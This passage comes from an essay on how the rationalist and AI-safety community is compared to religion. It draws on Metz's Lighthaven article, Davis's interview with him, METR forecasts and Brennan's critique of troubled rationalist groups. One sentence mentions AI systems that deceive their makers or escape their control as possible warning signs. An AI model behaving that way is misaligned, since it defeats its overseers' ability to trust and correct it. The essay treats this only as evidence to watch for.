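Stories with texts, struggles and turning points can resemble religious ones, and the best-known comparison with religion appeared in The New York Times on 4 August 2025. The reporter, Cade Metz, described Lighthaven as a temple. It is a gated group of buildings in Berkeley that hosts rationalist events and the MATS summer programme. People meet there every Tuesday evening to discuss the Sequences, "almost like a Bible study". Each December hundreds of members celebrate the winter solstice with songs and speeches about the fate of the world. Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, said that "religion is text and story and ritual" and found all three in the movement.

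Joseph spent the summer of 2024 at Lighthaven as a MATS fellow. She remembered roses, stone cherubs, a mirror that reminded her of HPMOR and a locked door with Yudkowsky's name on it. "All of this feels mythic," she said. She compared its appeal to that of the Manhattan Project, which was certainly mythic to its scientists but also produced the atomic bomb.

Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, put the charge more harshly, telling Metz that fundamentalist religions get people to ignore present problems for the sake of "some fantastical future". In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein extends the comparison to the whole industry, citing its digital gods and threats of damnation. He recalls that his teacher Sherwin Wine, an atheist rabbi, used to say when discussing technology that there was no God, but that he had never said "there wouldn't be one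 in the future". The joke fits Yudkowsky's views in 1997, when he wanted a superintelligence to tell humanity what was right, better than his later fear of one.

In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres argues more broadly that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up belong to the same futuristic faith and disagree only about how it ends. The argument has some merit, since both camps expect machines to transform everything. But if the two camps share one religion, religion can't explain why somebody moves from one to the other, which is what Yudkowsky's story and several others are about.

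Eight days after the Times article, the blogger Zack Davis, who has also criticised the rationalists, questioned Metz and published the transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. Davis asked why Metz had written "near-religious concerns" instead of just "concerns", and why, in a recorded commentary, he had called the case for powerful AI "an argument based on faith". Metz answered that nobody knew how to build such a machine and that readers needed to know that. Davis agreed that nobody knew how, but said that an uncertain argument about probabilities is different from a leap of faith.

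Davis's example was work by METR, a research group that measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take a person. It had found that the length of task they could complete was doubling every seven months. If that continued, a system that could manage an hour's work would have successors able to manage a 40-hour week after

log₂(40) × 7 months ≈ 37 months

A forecast like this can be proven wrong publicly within a few years. Metz replied that trends sometimes stop, and that the same group had found that AI tools slowed programmers down. Both were fair objections to the evidence, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the case rested on faith.

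Davis also raised the example of Hinton, who had said that his independent impression put the existential threat at more than 50%, and who had clearly not got the idea from a Harry Potter novel. Metz replied that many of Hinton's former students disagreed with him. Davis accepted that, but saw well-informed people on both sides and wondered why only one side had faith. Hinton is a strong example for Davis, though he had some contact with these circles, including a conversation with Bostrom in 2015.

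Davis had the stronger argument about words. Delio's terms "text", "story" and "ritual" describe a community's habits and would fit a law school or a regiment almost as well. They don't show whether the community's beliefs are true. Metz's doubt about whether powerful AI was coming also looks weaker now, since much of the evidence he found lacking appeared during the following year. The claim that such machines would kill everyone is harder to test, because if it came true no one would survive to confirm it. People can still look for partial signs, such as systems that deceive their makers or escape their control, and change their estimates accordingly. Garfinkel and Casper both gave up large parts of the argument that had once persuaded them and kept working on AI.

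One reader of the interview suggested that rationalists had also misunderstood the insult. Many of them look down on religion, so they take "near-religious" to mean baseless. Many Times readers are religious, and to them it might mean that a concern is morally demanding and related to the end of the world, which few people at Lighthaven would deny.

### Brennan's criticism from inside

Ozy Brennan was master of ceremonies at the solstice that Metz described, and warned the audience that if humanity fails, "100 percent of the children will die". In the same month as Metz's article, Brennan published the essay on troubled rationalist groups that includes Mike Blume's story. The essay is a more useful criticism than the comparison with religion because it shows how a particular kind of story can do harm.

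Brennan thinks the early rationalist writings, including HPMOR, favoured a lone hero who defies an uncaring world. The work of reducing the danger involves paperwork, small changes to code and tests of which social media post gets more clicks. Most people adjust to this. Blume became a programmer who gives money to AI safety and global health. Others wanted heroism as large as the threat, and some of them ended up in groups that spent ten hours at a time discussing one another's psychology. One of Brennan's interviewees called the appeal "a story in which they matter". The same story could also make people obsess over whether they were bad, because every small failure seemed to affect the fate of the world.

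Academics who study such groups often treat beliefs as secondary to isolation, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Most of the former members Brennan interviewed insisted that the beliefs had caused the harm. Their accounts are a reason not to explain every conversion by the company people kept. But people trained to prize ideas would be likely to say this, and Brennan's own evidence is mixed, since the groups that went wrong also tended to cut themselves off from outsiders.

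Brennan is especially wary of the scene in which someone stops trusting the experts and works things out alone. Turner told himself that, given enough evidence, he had the right to disagree with real experts even if they all agreed with one another, and this led to a change of supervisor. But Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in two of the troubled groups, told Brennan that some people who reject conventional opinion can't form good conclusions by themselves, so they look for somebody else to follow. "They do outsource their thinking to others," she said, "but not to the typical authorities." Such a person could sincerely say that they had thought independently.

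Brennan allows that rationalists may go wrong no more often than other people, only more interestingly, and credits them with warning about AI before most others did. Brennan advises people to be more suspicious of a chain of reasoning the longer and more abstract it gets, particularly if it concludes that nothing else matters. Brennan also says that before accepting something because everyone nearby seems to believe it, people should check the argument themselves or ask a friend outside the group whom nobody in it introduced to them. Tsimerman, who invited Gowers onto his panel, and Jessica Wang, who gave him the book, had both already turned to AI safety. That leaves Gowers with the slower option of checking the argument himself, which he has begun to do on his blog.
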